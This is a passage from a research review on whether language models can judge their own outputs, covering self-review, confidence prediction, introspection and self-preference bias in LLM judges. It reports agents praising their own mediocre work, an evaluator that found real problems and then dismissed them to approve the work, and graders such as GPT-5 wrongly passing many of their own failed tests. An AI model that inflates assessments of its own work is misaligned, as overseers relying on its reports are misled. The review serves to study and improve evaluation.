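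Song excluded one of the three original-session runs after finding most of its reported problems word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With that run included, the fresh session's advantage over a single review would have been significant. Song also inserted the errors into the model's text, so they were not the model's own mistakes. If self-attribution bias is strongest for a model's own mistakes, this design would tend to understate the benefit of a fresh session.

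Even in a fresh context, a model can grade very poorly. In their main experiment, Kaddour and colleagues gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark where changes average about 107 lines. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the probability that the patch was correct. It was given the task and the patch, and could explore the code but not run tests.

| Model | Average estimate | Patches that were correct | AUROC |
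|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three graders were overconfident by at least 34 points and little better than chance at ranking patches. They did slightly better when they saw only the task and the code before any work began, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the grader from how hard the task is. The models, the prompts or the difficulty of the tasks could explain the contrast with the 0.99, but a developer can't assume that a new context will bring discrimination close to that level.

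Asking the grader to look for bugs before it gave an estimate reduced overconfidence. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's calibration improved because it lowered its estimates for both correct and incorrect patches (by 11 and 12 points), so the prompt didn't help it tell them apart. Claude lowered its estimates by 16 points for incorrect patches and 8 for correct ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Claude could have become better at telling them apart, but the sample was too small to establish this.

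An Anthropic engineer likewise reported in 2026 that agents building whole applications confidently praised their own mediocre work. Giving the evaluation to a separate agent helped, but in early runs that agent found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer had to revise the evaluator's instructions several times, but this was still much easier than making the original agent critical of its own work.

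A stricter reviewer also has drawbacks. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work, and that fixing them all leads to needless code. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured a related problem with newer models in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*. They collected 212 changes to open-source projects that had each introduced a defect developers later repaired. An agent received the original task, wrote a patch, then reviewed it and fixed any problems it found.

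For Claude Opus 5, the review raised the share of tasks completed without the later defect from 24.5% to 35.8%, but the share with the original task completed, with or without the defect, fell from 77.8% to 68.4%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the first share rose from 18.4% to 24.1% and the second fell from 84.4% to 69.8%. Patel and colleagues didn't compare a fresh context with the original one, so it's unclear whether self-attribution limited the gains. GPT-5.6 Sol did better with no review but an initial prompt telling it to consider unstated edge cases. It completed 31.6% of the tasks without the later defect, and its success on the original task fell by only 2 percentage points.

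## Predicting which answers are correct: a model's own and other models'

A grader that reviews its own answer in a fresh context sees the same text as any other grader, but it could still have an advantage because the same network produced the answer. If its internal states reflect whether the answer came from firm knowledge or a guess, it may predict its own mistakes better than another model can. Researchers call this privileged access or privileged knowledge, and some call using it introspection. The test for privileged access is whether a model predicts its own correctness better than a different model can predict it from the same information. Good calibration on its own answers isn't enough evidence, since the model may only be telling hard questions from easy ones.

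### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied two kinds of self-assessment in models with up to 52 billion parameters. With one of these, P(True), the largest model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones on trivia, mathematics and code. Its judgments were reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included examples of such judgments, but less so without them. Judging its own answers was harder than judging answers from elsewhere, because models tend to find their own more plausible.

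The second measure, P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate, before it has written or seen any answer, of how likely it is to answer a question correctly. The researchers had each model answer every training question 30 times, then trained it to predict the share of correct attempts. After training on trivia questions alone, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on completing stories. Its calibration transferred poorly to the new tasks, where it was mostly underconfident. P(IK) also depended on the context. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall came before the question.

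A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. On average, a model gave a P(IK) of about 47% to questions that only it got right and 41% to questions that only the other got right. P(IK) therefore contained some information specific to the model, but not much.

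The researchers also trained each model to predict its own success and the other's. For A's answers, the AUROC was 0.863 whichever model made the prediction. For B's answers, it was 0.872 when B made the prediction and 0.846 when A did. Wu's formula subtracts the average AUROC for predicting the other model from the average for self-prediction, which gives self-prediction an advantage of 0.013.

### Applying one model's confidence estimates to another's answers

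Kadavath and colleagues linked good confidence estimates to self-knowledge, but Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned open LLaMA-2 and Mistral models on about 20,000 graded answers to estimate the chance that an answer was correct. About 1,000 examples were enough to beat simpler methods such as asking the model for a percentage. After this training, Mistral 7B was better at telling LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones than LLaMA-2 7B was.

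This result shows that confidence estimation can work across models, but it doesn't rule out privileged access. Mistral may have been able to answer more of the questions correctly, and that could have outweighed any advantage LLaMA-2 had in judging its own answers.

Another of their experiments tested how well a predictor could do from the question alone. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong options but kept the original labels, which recorded whether the model had been right. The new answers had no connection to the labels, so a predictor could learn only which kinds of question the model tended to get wrong. It still did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. Much of a model's apparent ability to identify its own mistakes may therefore come from recognizing difficult topics.

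### Two models predicting themselves and each other

Separating privileged access from general ability requires two models that each predict both their own correctness and the other's. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on MMLU questions in *Generalized Correctness Models*. The models wrote free-form responses averaging 198 tokens (word pieces), and a judge given the correct answers graded them. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on roughly 10,000 graded examples to predict whether a named model was right. The predictor received only the question in one condition and both the question and the response in the other.

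A predictor that sees the response can compare it with what it knows about the subject. A more knowledgeable model should be better at this no matter which model wrote the response, and its knowledge could hide a small benefit of self-prediction. Without the response, a predictor can still estimate how hard the question is and use what it learned in training about the other model's strengths and weaknesses. If a model also has private information about its own chances of being correct, it should outperform another model here, since neither has an answer to check.

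| Predictor | Model predicted | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy, with response | AUROC, question only | AUROC, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Itself | 73.7% | 76.8% | 0.730 | 0.791 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1% | 76.1% | 0.737 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 75.1% | 0.703 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Itself | 69.4% | 73.0% | 0.728 | 0.775 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Itself | 83.1% | 84.6% | 0.763 | 0.838 |
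| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | 82.8% | 84.4% | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 78.2% | 84.4% | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3 70B | Itself | 77.6% | 80.7% | 0.747 | 0.788 |

The two predictors were about equally accurate for every model predicted when they saw only the question, but Qwen was the better predictor of both models when the response was included, in both the small and the large pair. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen2.5 72B answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 3 70B answers 78.3%. They conclude that a predictor's strength matters more than whether it wrote the answer.

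The question-only accuracies of the large models are weak evidence, however. Llama 3 70B is right about 78% of the time, so always predicting "correct" would be about 78% accurate, as good as either trained model. The same is true of predictions about Qwen2.5 72B. This strategy doesn't improve AUROC, so AUROC is the better measure here. By Wu's formula, self-prediction's AUROC advantage was 0.009 in the small pair and 0.013 in the large one, close to the 0.013 from 2022. With about 3,500 test questions, differences this small could be due to chance, but all three favor self-prediction. The data are compatible with no privileged access or with a very small amount.

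When the predictors saw the response, the formula's result turned negative, at −0.014 for the small pair and −0.017 for the large one. After allowing for differences in ability, models were slightly worse at judging their own responses. One would expect this if a model's errors are disproportionately ones it can't detect.

Fine-tuning might have destroyed self-knowledge that the original models had, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five models without this fine-tuning, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model predicted which of its own and the other models' answers were correct. The average AUROC was 0.685 for a model's own answers and 0.694 for another model's. Qwen3 8B was the best predictor of all five models, but its score was lowest on its own answers.

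The stronger grader was also more accurate when both models came from the same family. Gemma 3 4B was 68.7% accurate when judging its own responses, while Gemma 3 27B was 83.1% accurate on the same responses.

### One predictor trained on eight models' records

If a model has little private information about its own correctness, a single predictor can serve many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the graded responses of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and called the result a generalized correctness model. They compared it with eight specialists, each a copy of Qwen3 8B trained on one model's graded responses. The general predictor was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than the specialists on average, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. It also predicted Qwen3 8B's correctness better than a copy trained only on Qwen3 8B's responses, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835.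 However, it had the advantage of training on more examples in total than any one specialist.

The general predictor also worked on a larger model that was absent from its training data. When it predicted Qwen3 32B's correctness, its ECE was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3 32B's own P(True). Qwen3 32B had no training in estimating its confidence, so this comparison doesn't test for privileged access. The two methods also differed mainly in calibration, as their AUROCs were close (0.877 and 0.861). Discrimination differed much more for Llama 3 70B, whose record was in the training data. The general predictor had an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True).

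The predictor transferred less well to new kinds of question. After training on MMLU, it ranked answers to trivia questions as well as a predictor trained on trivia did, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. Adjusting its scores with 5% of the trivia data reduced its ECE to 0.031. On new material, developers may therefore be able to trust such a predictor's ranking of answers before they can trust its probabilities.

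To find out what information made the predictions accurate, Xiao and colleagues gave predictors the question alone, the question and the chosen letter, or the question and the full response. Adding the letter raised accuracy by about 7 points for the general predictor and 4 for specialists. The full response raised it further, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to answer phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and a plain "4". But the responses to mathematics questions often contained reasoning, and the predictors may also have detected errors in it, so phrasing probably accounts for only part of this further gain.

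Knowing which model wrote the answer also helped. When the general predictor otherwise saw only the question and the letter, removing the author model's name reduced its accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. Part of its accuracy evidently comes from having learned which models are weak on which questions. An outside grader can learn this from a record of a model's past answers, but the model itself has no such record unless someone provides it.

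### Agreement between models can hide private knowledge

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons of this kind can miss privileged knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Signs in Llama's internal states that Llama will succeed therefore also predict fairly well whether Qwen will. A predictor that uses Llama's states can then match one that uses Qwen's own, even if Qwen has privileged knowledge.

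The researchers recorded the internal states of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B as each model read a question. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these states whether a particular model would answer correctly. Across all questions, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage over another model's in predicting whether it would answer correctly. When the researchers tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own states gave a small but statistically significant advantage on all three factual datasets and none on the two mathematical ones.

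In a test with Qwen3 32B, a much larger model, using its own states gave an AUROC advantage of 0.022 and 0.015 on two of the factual datasets and zero on the third. For the three smaller models, the factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues think this could reflect the retrieval of facts from memory, which differs from model to model.

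Restricting the test to disagreements exaggerates the advantage, though. Across all questions, signs that Llama will succeed also suggest that Qwen will, so a probe that predicts Qwen's success from Llama's states learns to associate them with success. On the selected questions, Llama succeeds exactly when Qwen fails, so the same signs lead the probe to the wrong prediction. The consistent gap on factual questions is still evidence that the states contain information specific to each model. But a developer has to grade all the answers, and over the full set the advantage almost disappeared. A probe can also find information in a model's states that the model doesn't use when asked for its confidence.

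### Models predicting and explaining their own behaviour

Models have a much clearer advantage when they predict what they will do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their replies to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character would be or whether the reply would favour the wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same examples.

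On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Wu's formula gives a self-prediction advantage of about 15 percentage points. For question-only predictions of correctness, the same formula gives an advantage of half a percentage point for Xiao and colleagues' small pair and slightly less than zero for their large pair. The difference between the two sets of results is large, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

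More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training that included no questions about itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. They suggest that the model simulates itself by first computing what it would reply and then working out the property of that reply, all within a single pass through the network. This would also explain why the models failed on properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

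*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) found a similar advantage for questions about a model's internal workings. In one task, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and trained models to predict whether and how Qwen3 8B's answer would change without it. A trained copy of Qwen3 8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Self-simulation could explain much of this advantage, because Qwen can answer the question itself to see what its answer would be without the hint.

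Another task was to describe what a given pattern of activity inside Llama 3.1 8B represented. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the series, did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself. Qwen3 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse. The advantage depended on how similar the explainer was to Llama 3.1 8B, so this kind of privileged access can extend to a closely related model.

Models' explanations of their behaviour may contain private information too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much explanations help a separate model predict what the explained model will do. It reports that a model's own explanations helped more than those from models in other families, even when those models were stronger. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce a reasoning trace that they could have consulted.

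Privileged access doesn't appear in every test of this kind. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models about grammar and word prediction, then compared their replies with the probabilities they assigned to the text. A model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than one would expect from another model with nearly identical knowledge.

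### Correctness depends on the model and on the world

Binder and colleagues point out a difference that could reconcile these findings. The second character of a reply depends only on the reply, but its correctness also depends on a fact about the world. Write $a_M(q)$ for model $M$'s answer to question $q$ and $t(q)$ for the true answer. Then correctness is

$$C_M(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_M(q) = t(q), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

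A model might learn $a_M(q)$ before writing it by simulating itself, but it learns nothing new about $t(q)$ this way. If the model believes a falsehood, the simulated answer will look right to it. Another model that knows the truth can better spot the error once it sees the answer.

This account explains why privileged access should add little to grading a finished answer, since every grader can read $a_M(q)$. It is less clear why privileged access also adds so little before the answer exists. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, seeing the chosen letter made a specialist about 4 points more accurate. A model that could foresee its own letter might have a similar advantage over an outsider, but its actual advantage was at most about half a point. This may be partly because the responses were long and sometimes included reasoning, and Binder and colleagues found that models can't predict properties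 of long outputs.

The difference between facts and mathematics fits this explanation. A model may retrieve a fact in a single pass, so its states can show whether the retrieval is going well before it replies. A mathematics problem usually takes many written steps, and until the model has written them, it may predict its success little better than an outsider can. A model also has less room for an advantage in predicting its own answers on factual and mathematical questions because models largely succeed and fail on the same ones, whereas Binder and colleagues chose tasks on which models behave differently.

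But a model doesn't always have privileged access to facts that depend on it. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a model would change its answer when the user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Perhaps another model can easily recognise the questions on which a model will change its answer. Training matters as well. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with only 32.6% accuracy, about the same as always guessing its most common response. The models in Song's linguistic tests had no such training, which may be why they showed no advantage.

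### Deciding when to delegate

Few tests of whether the most capable models know their own limits have included an outside predictor. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes the Delegate Game, in which a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose accuracy it has seen. The model aims to maximise the team's score, so it should keep the questions it would get right and delegate the rest.

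Eight of 11 models, all from leading developers, raised the team's accuracy above chance on difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on factual questions with short answers. Some of the models that failed on the factual questions succeeded when the same questions had multiple-choice options. The format therefore explains part of the difference, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence of private knowledge about facts. The correlation between a model's decision to answer and its correctness in an earlier test never exceeded 0.32, and some of that correlation could come from visible cues, such as the length of the question.

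Training can make such decisions much better. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to choose between solving a problem and delegating it before attempting an answer. For Qwen3 4B on mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the quality of these choices from 0.51 to 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights both decisions equally, and left the model's ability to solve the problems intact. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct choices lowered the score to 0.41, and the model kept only 13% of its original problem-solving performance. Developers who train a model to assess itself therefore have to measure its abilities again afterwards, because the training may have changed them.

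Neither experiment had a second model make the same decisions about the first. A model can delegate well by recognising questions that are hard for everyone, so these results don't show that it has private information about its own correctness. The largest models in a crossed test of correctness are still Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024, and newer or larger models might have more privileged access.

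## Judges that compare or score their own output alongside other models'

In most evaluations, a grader picks the better of two existing answers or scores several in turn, whereas a model deciding whether to delegate a question judges itself before any answer exists. A grader may favour its own answer when it is among those being judged, which researchers call self-preference. In a comparison, the probability that the grader votes for an answer serves as its confidence that the answer is better. If it votes for its own answers more often than they are actually better, it is overconfident about its own work.

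### From self-recognition to harmful self-preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare news summaries and found that a model's ability to recognise its own summaries correlated with its preference for them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed a cause that doesn't require recognition. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, meaning the model assigns it high probability. If graders favour low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it, they will usually favour their own.

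A grader can be right to prefer its own answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated deserved preferences from harmful ones by using mathematics, code and MMLU questions, where the right answer is known. They counted a preference as harmful only if the grader's own answer was worse, and found that graders still tended to favour themselves in such cases.

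### Splitting the bias into its parts

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this stricter measure mistakes poor grading for favouritism. Suppose a grader compares its own answer with a reference model's, and an outside check, such as an answer key, determines which is better. Their analysis uses three quantities:

- Acc is the share of questions on which the grader's own answer is the better one.
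- LSP, legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the grader votes for its own answer when that answer is better.
- ILSP, illegitimate self-preference, is the same probability when its own answer is worse.

Over all questions, the grader votes for itself with an average probability of Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. A perfect grader would do so with a probability of Acc. Subtracting one from the other gives the bias:

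$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\times\text{ILSP} \;-\; \text{Acc}\times(1-\text{LSP}).$$

The first term is undeserved credit that the grader gives its own answers, and the second is deserved credit that it withholds from them. With an Acc of 0.6, an ILSP of 0.40 and an LSP of 0.85, the first term is 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 and the second is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, so the bias is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07.

A grader can have such a bias even if authorship has no effect on its choices. If it picks at random, LSP and ILSP are both 0.5. Its bias is then 0.20 when its own answers are better 30% of the time, and −0.20 when they are better 70% of the time. A weak model that guesses will therefore appear to favor its own answers, and a strong one will appear to favor other models' answers. Using ILSP alone doesn't solve the problem, because a grader that guesses still picks its own answer in half the cases where that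 answer is worse.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore add a control. They take a question on which the grader's answer lost to the reference answer, find another model whose answer also lost to it, and put that answer in place of the grader's. The grader now has no answer of its own to favour. Self-preference is the difference between the two probabilities:

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{vote for own losing answer}) - \Pr(\text{vote for another model's losing answer}).$$

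In the example above, the grader gave its own losing answers a 40% chance. If it gives other models' losing answers a 35% chance, only 5 of the 40 percentage points are due to the answer being its own.

### Four earlier designs with the control added

The researchers repeated four published designs with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. One was the design with checkable answers by Chen, Wei and colleagues. Another covered open-ended requests, truthfulness and translation, and a panel of three other models decided which answer was better. The other two were the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues and a reading-comprehension test by Mahbub and Feng. Each grader saw every pair in both orders, so a preference for the first or second position would cancel out.

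The table shows ten of the 54 combinations of task and grader. The votes for other models' answers are calculated as the votes for the grader's own answers minus the reported difference.

| Task | Grader | Votes for its own losing answers | Votes for other models' losing answers | Difference (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
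| MMLU | Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 | 173 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Code | Qwen2.5 32B | 15.3% | 14.8% | 0.5 | 56 |
| Open-ended requests | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| Open-ended requests | Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 | 324 |
| Translation | Llama 3.1 8B | 42.4% | 39.3% | 3.1 | 690 |
| Reading comprehension | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 | 2,341 |
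| News summaries (XSum) | GPT-4 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

In 28 of the 54 combinations, the grader favoured its own losing answers by a statistically significant margin, about 10 points on average. In 21, the difference was zero or negative. Self-preference therefore remains after the control, but it is far smaller than in the raw figures, and many graders don't show it at all.

The headline figure of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 89.6%, appears with three different meanings. In the abstract, it is the share of all self-preference covered by the combinations that remain significant. In the introduction, it is the share of self-preference explained by uncertain grading. In the plain-language summary, it is the share of reported instances without true self-preference, which can't be right if about half of the combinations remain significant.

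The data support the paper's introduction. Outside the news summaries, subtracting the control reduces measured self-preference by an average of 89.6% across the other 50 combinations. In points, the average falls from 39 to 5. The reductions vary widely, and the 89.6% average includes some of more than 100%, for graders that favoured other models' answers. The reduction was 63% for Qwen2.5 72B on mathematics and 47% for Gemma 2 9B on open-ended requests.

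Larger models kept more of their self-preference. On MMLU, the difference for the Qwen2.5 series rose with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters through 10.3, 12.9 and 17.1 to 19.3 at 72 billion. But the control assumes that the two losing answers are equally bad, and a large model's wrong answer may be more convincing than a small model's.

Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only the two models closest to the grader in overall accuracy. Averaged over mathematics, code and MMLU, the difference for Qwen2.5 32B fell from 11.6 points to 3.9, with a standard error of 3.9. For Qwen2.5 72B it fell from 12.8 to 7.9. They consider their results robust to the choice of substitute, but some of the large models' apparent favouritism may well come from their errors looking better. The mismatch could be reversed in the news summaries, because the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came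 from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better than GPT-4's even when they lost.

The researchers also measured the entropy of the votes, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 vote and 0 for a certain one. The entropy of votes on a grader's own losing answers correlated strongly (0.85) with the entropy of votes on other models' losing answers. They take this to mean that a grader is about equally confident in both cases. The correlation suggests that the same tasks make a grader unsure whoever wrote the answer, but it would be just as high if votes on the grader's own answers were always slightly more certain.

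Chen, Wei and colleagues had reported that having the grader reason in writing before it votes was a remedy, but it gave mixed results under the control. With reasoning, the difference fell from 23.3 points to 9.7 for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, but rose from −2.8 points to 18.4 for Qwen2.5 14B on mathematics.

None of this makes the graders safer to use. Qwen2.5 3B hardly favours its own answers, but it can't identify the right one. It gave its own losing MMLU answers a 54% chance of being better and other models' losing answers 51%.

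### Pass/fail criteria

Many newer benchmarks replace comparisons with rubrics, lists of criteria that an output either meets or doesn't. A yes/no question about a single output depends less on the judge's taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether rubrics also remove self-preference, using twelve models to both produce the outputs and grade them.

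Two of the benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval consists of instructions such as "no commas". For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the researchers turned each hidden test into a criterion and asked the grader whether the submitted program met it. There were 5,685 tests for 177 problems.

Let $F_J(G)$ be the share of the criteria failed by model $G$ that grader $J$ wrongly marks as met. This is a false positive rate, calculated separately for each author. The harmful self-preference ratio compares the rate for the grader's own outputs with the average rate for the set $S_J$ of models outside its family:

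$$\text{ratio}(J) = \frac{F_J(J)}{\frac{1}{|S_J|}\sum_{G \in S_J} F_J(G)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the grader misses its own failures as often as those of unrelated models. The results on LiveCodeBench varied enormously:

| Grader | Accuracy over all verdicts | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Average rate for unrelated models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 20.15 |
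| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 115 of 578 (19.9%) | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 253 of 853 (29.7%) | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 396 of 1,042 (38.0%) | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1,629 of 2,095 (77.8%) | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 1,172 of 1,962 (59.7%) | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 60 of 953 (6.3%) | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio but was still the most accurate grader. Its own programs failed so few tests that its 128 wrong passes make up 2.3% of its verdicts on those programs and about 0.2% of all its verdicts, so they barely affect its accuracy. The ratio is large mainly because GPT-5 missed so few of the other models' failures. If it had missed 3.8% of them instead of 1.9%, its ratio would have been 10, even with the same verdicts on its own programs.

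GPT-5 let through 38% of its own failures but only 1.9% of other models', so testing it only on other models' programs would greatly overestimate how well it checks its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 also let through 38% of its own failures, and Llama 4 Maverick let through twice that share. A developer choosing a model to check its own code should therefore look at how often it misses its own failures before comparing that rate with its rate on other models' programs.

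The reported interval of 16.6 to 24.6 understates the uncertainty, because Pombal and colleagues calculated it by resampling individual verdicts as though they were independent. A grader that mistakes a faulty program for a correct one will probably pass most of the tests that the program fails, so 128 wrong passes may come from far fewer misjudged programs. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 wrong passes out of 32 failed instructions, and its interval is 0.48 to 2.53.

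More reasoning didn't lower the ratio on IFEval either. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 used high reasoning effort instead of its default setting, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92% and its ratio from 0.98 to 1.63. Compared with rubric grading, self-preference was much stronger when a grader had to choose between two outputs, and about as strong when it gave each output an overall score.

### Whether hard failures explain GPT-5's ratio

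Roytburg and colleagues' objection applies here too. A strong model's failures tend to be harder to judge than a weak model's, so the raw ratio compares hard cases with easy ones. Pombal and colleagues found that about 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs that the 12 graders judged with an average accuracy below 70%, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

To allow for this, the researchers grouped the programs by the graders' average accuracy. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 where accuracy was 50–60%, 14.7 at 60–70% and 7.4 at 70–80%. Difficulty seems to matter more for GPT-oss-120B. Its ratio fell to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, neither significantly different from 1, but was higher in some other groups.

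They also compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only the tests that both models' programs failed. This is close to Roytburg and colleagues' control, since both programs fail the same test on the same problem. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. The intervals were wide, but all stayed above 3. Differences in difficulty therefore explain a good part of the ratio of 20, but a substantial gap remains.

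Even this gap may not be favouritism. If GPT-5 misreads a problem the same way when it writes a program and when it grades it, it would pass its own faulty program but could still catch another model's program that fails for a different reason. GPT-oss-120B's verdicts support an explanation of this kind. It wrongly passed about 30% of GPT-5's failed tests but only 20% of its own. A preference for its own work can't explain that difference, but errors that related models share might.

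### Health advice and panels of graders

Self-preference can change a benchmark's scores when the criteria are subjective. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations, with criteria that range from accuracy to tone. Pombal and colleagues measured how far each grader's scores on HealthBench differed from the majority verdict of five models from different families, after correcting for the grader's general leniency or strictness.

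GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9. Llama 4 Maverick's score for itself was 0.2 points too low, which was within the margin of error, and Gemma 3 12B underrated itself by 2.1. A shift of 4 or 5 points could change the order of leading models. Some of the overrating may not be self-preference, because six other graders also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, and both Claude models overrated GPT-5, by 1 to 2.

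Five of the 12 graders had ratios below 1 on HealthBench, from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.96 for the smallest Qwen3 model. Ratios this close to 1 depend on which models are compared. When the researchers compared each model only with others of similar quality, Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13 and Qwen3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38 but stayed above 1.

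Graders were especially lenient towards their own answers on criteria about communication, global health and when to refer a patient to emergency care. They were also slightly more lenient on criteria that deduct points for a fault.

A common remedy is a panel of graders from different families that decides by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, a panel of five reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18 and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. However, the ratio can fall even if the panel catches fewer of GPT-5's failures than GPT-5 does alone. For example, a panel that wrongly passed 40% of them and 9.6% of unrelated models' failures would have a ratio of about 4.2, but would do worse than GPT-5 on both. On IFEval, the panel was at least as accurate as each of its members, although none of the reductions in the ratio was statistically significant.

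Pombal and colleagues compared nearly 2,500 possible panels and found that including accurate graders mattered more than drawing on many model families. They also found disagreement between graders to be a useful warning, since removing the criteria on which graders often disagreed reduced self-preference on IFEval. Disagreement does little to catch errors that all the graders share, which the researchers think explain part of the bias that remains after a vote.

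### Models that mark themselves down

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether models favor their own answers over equally good ones from other models. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from the other models.

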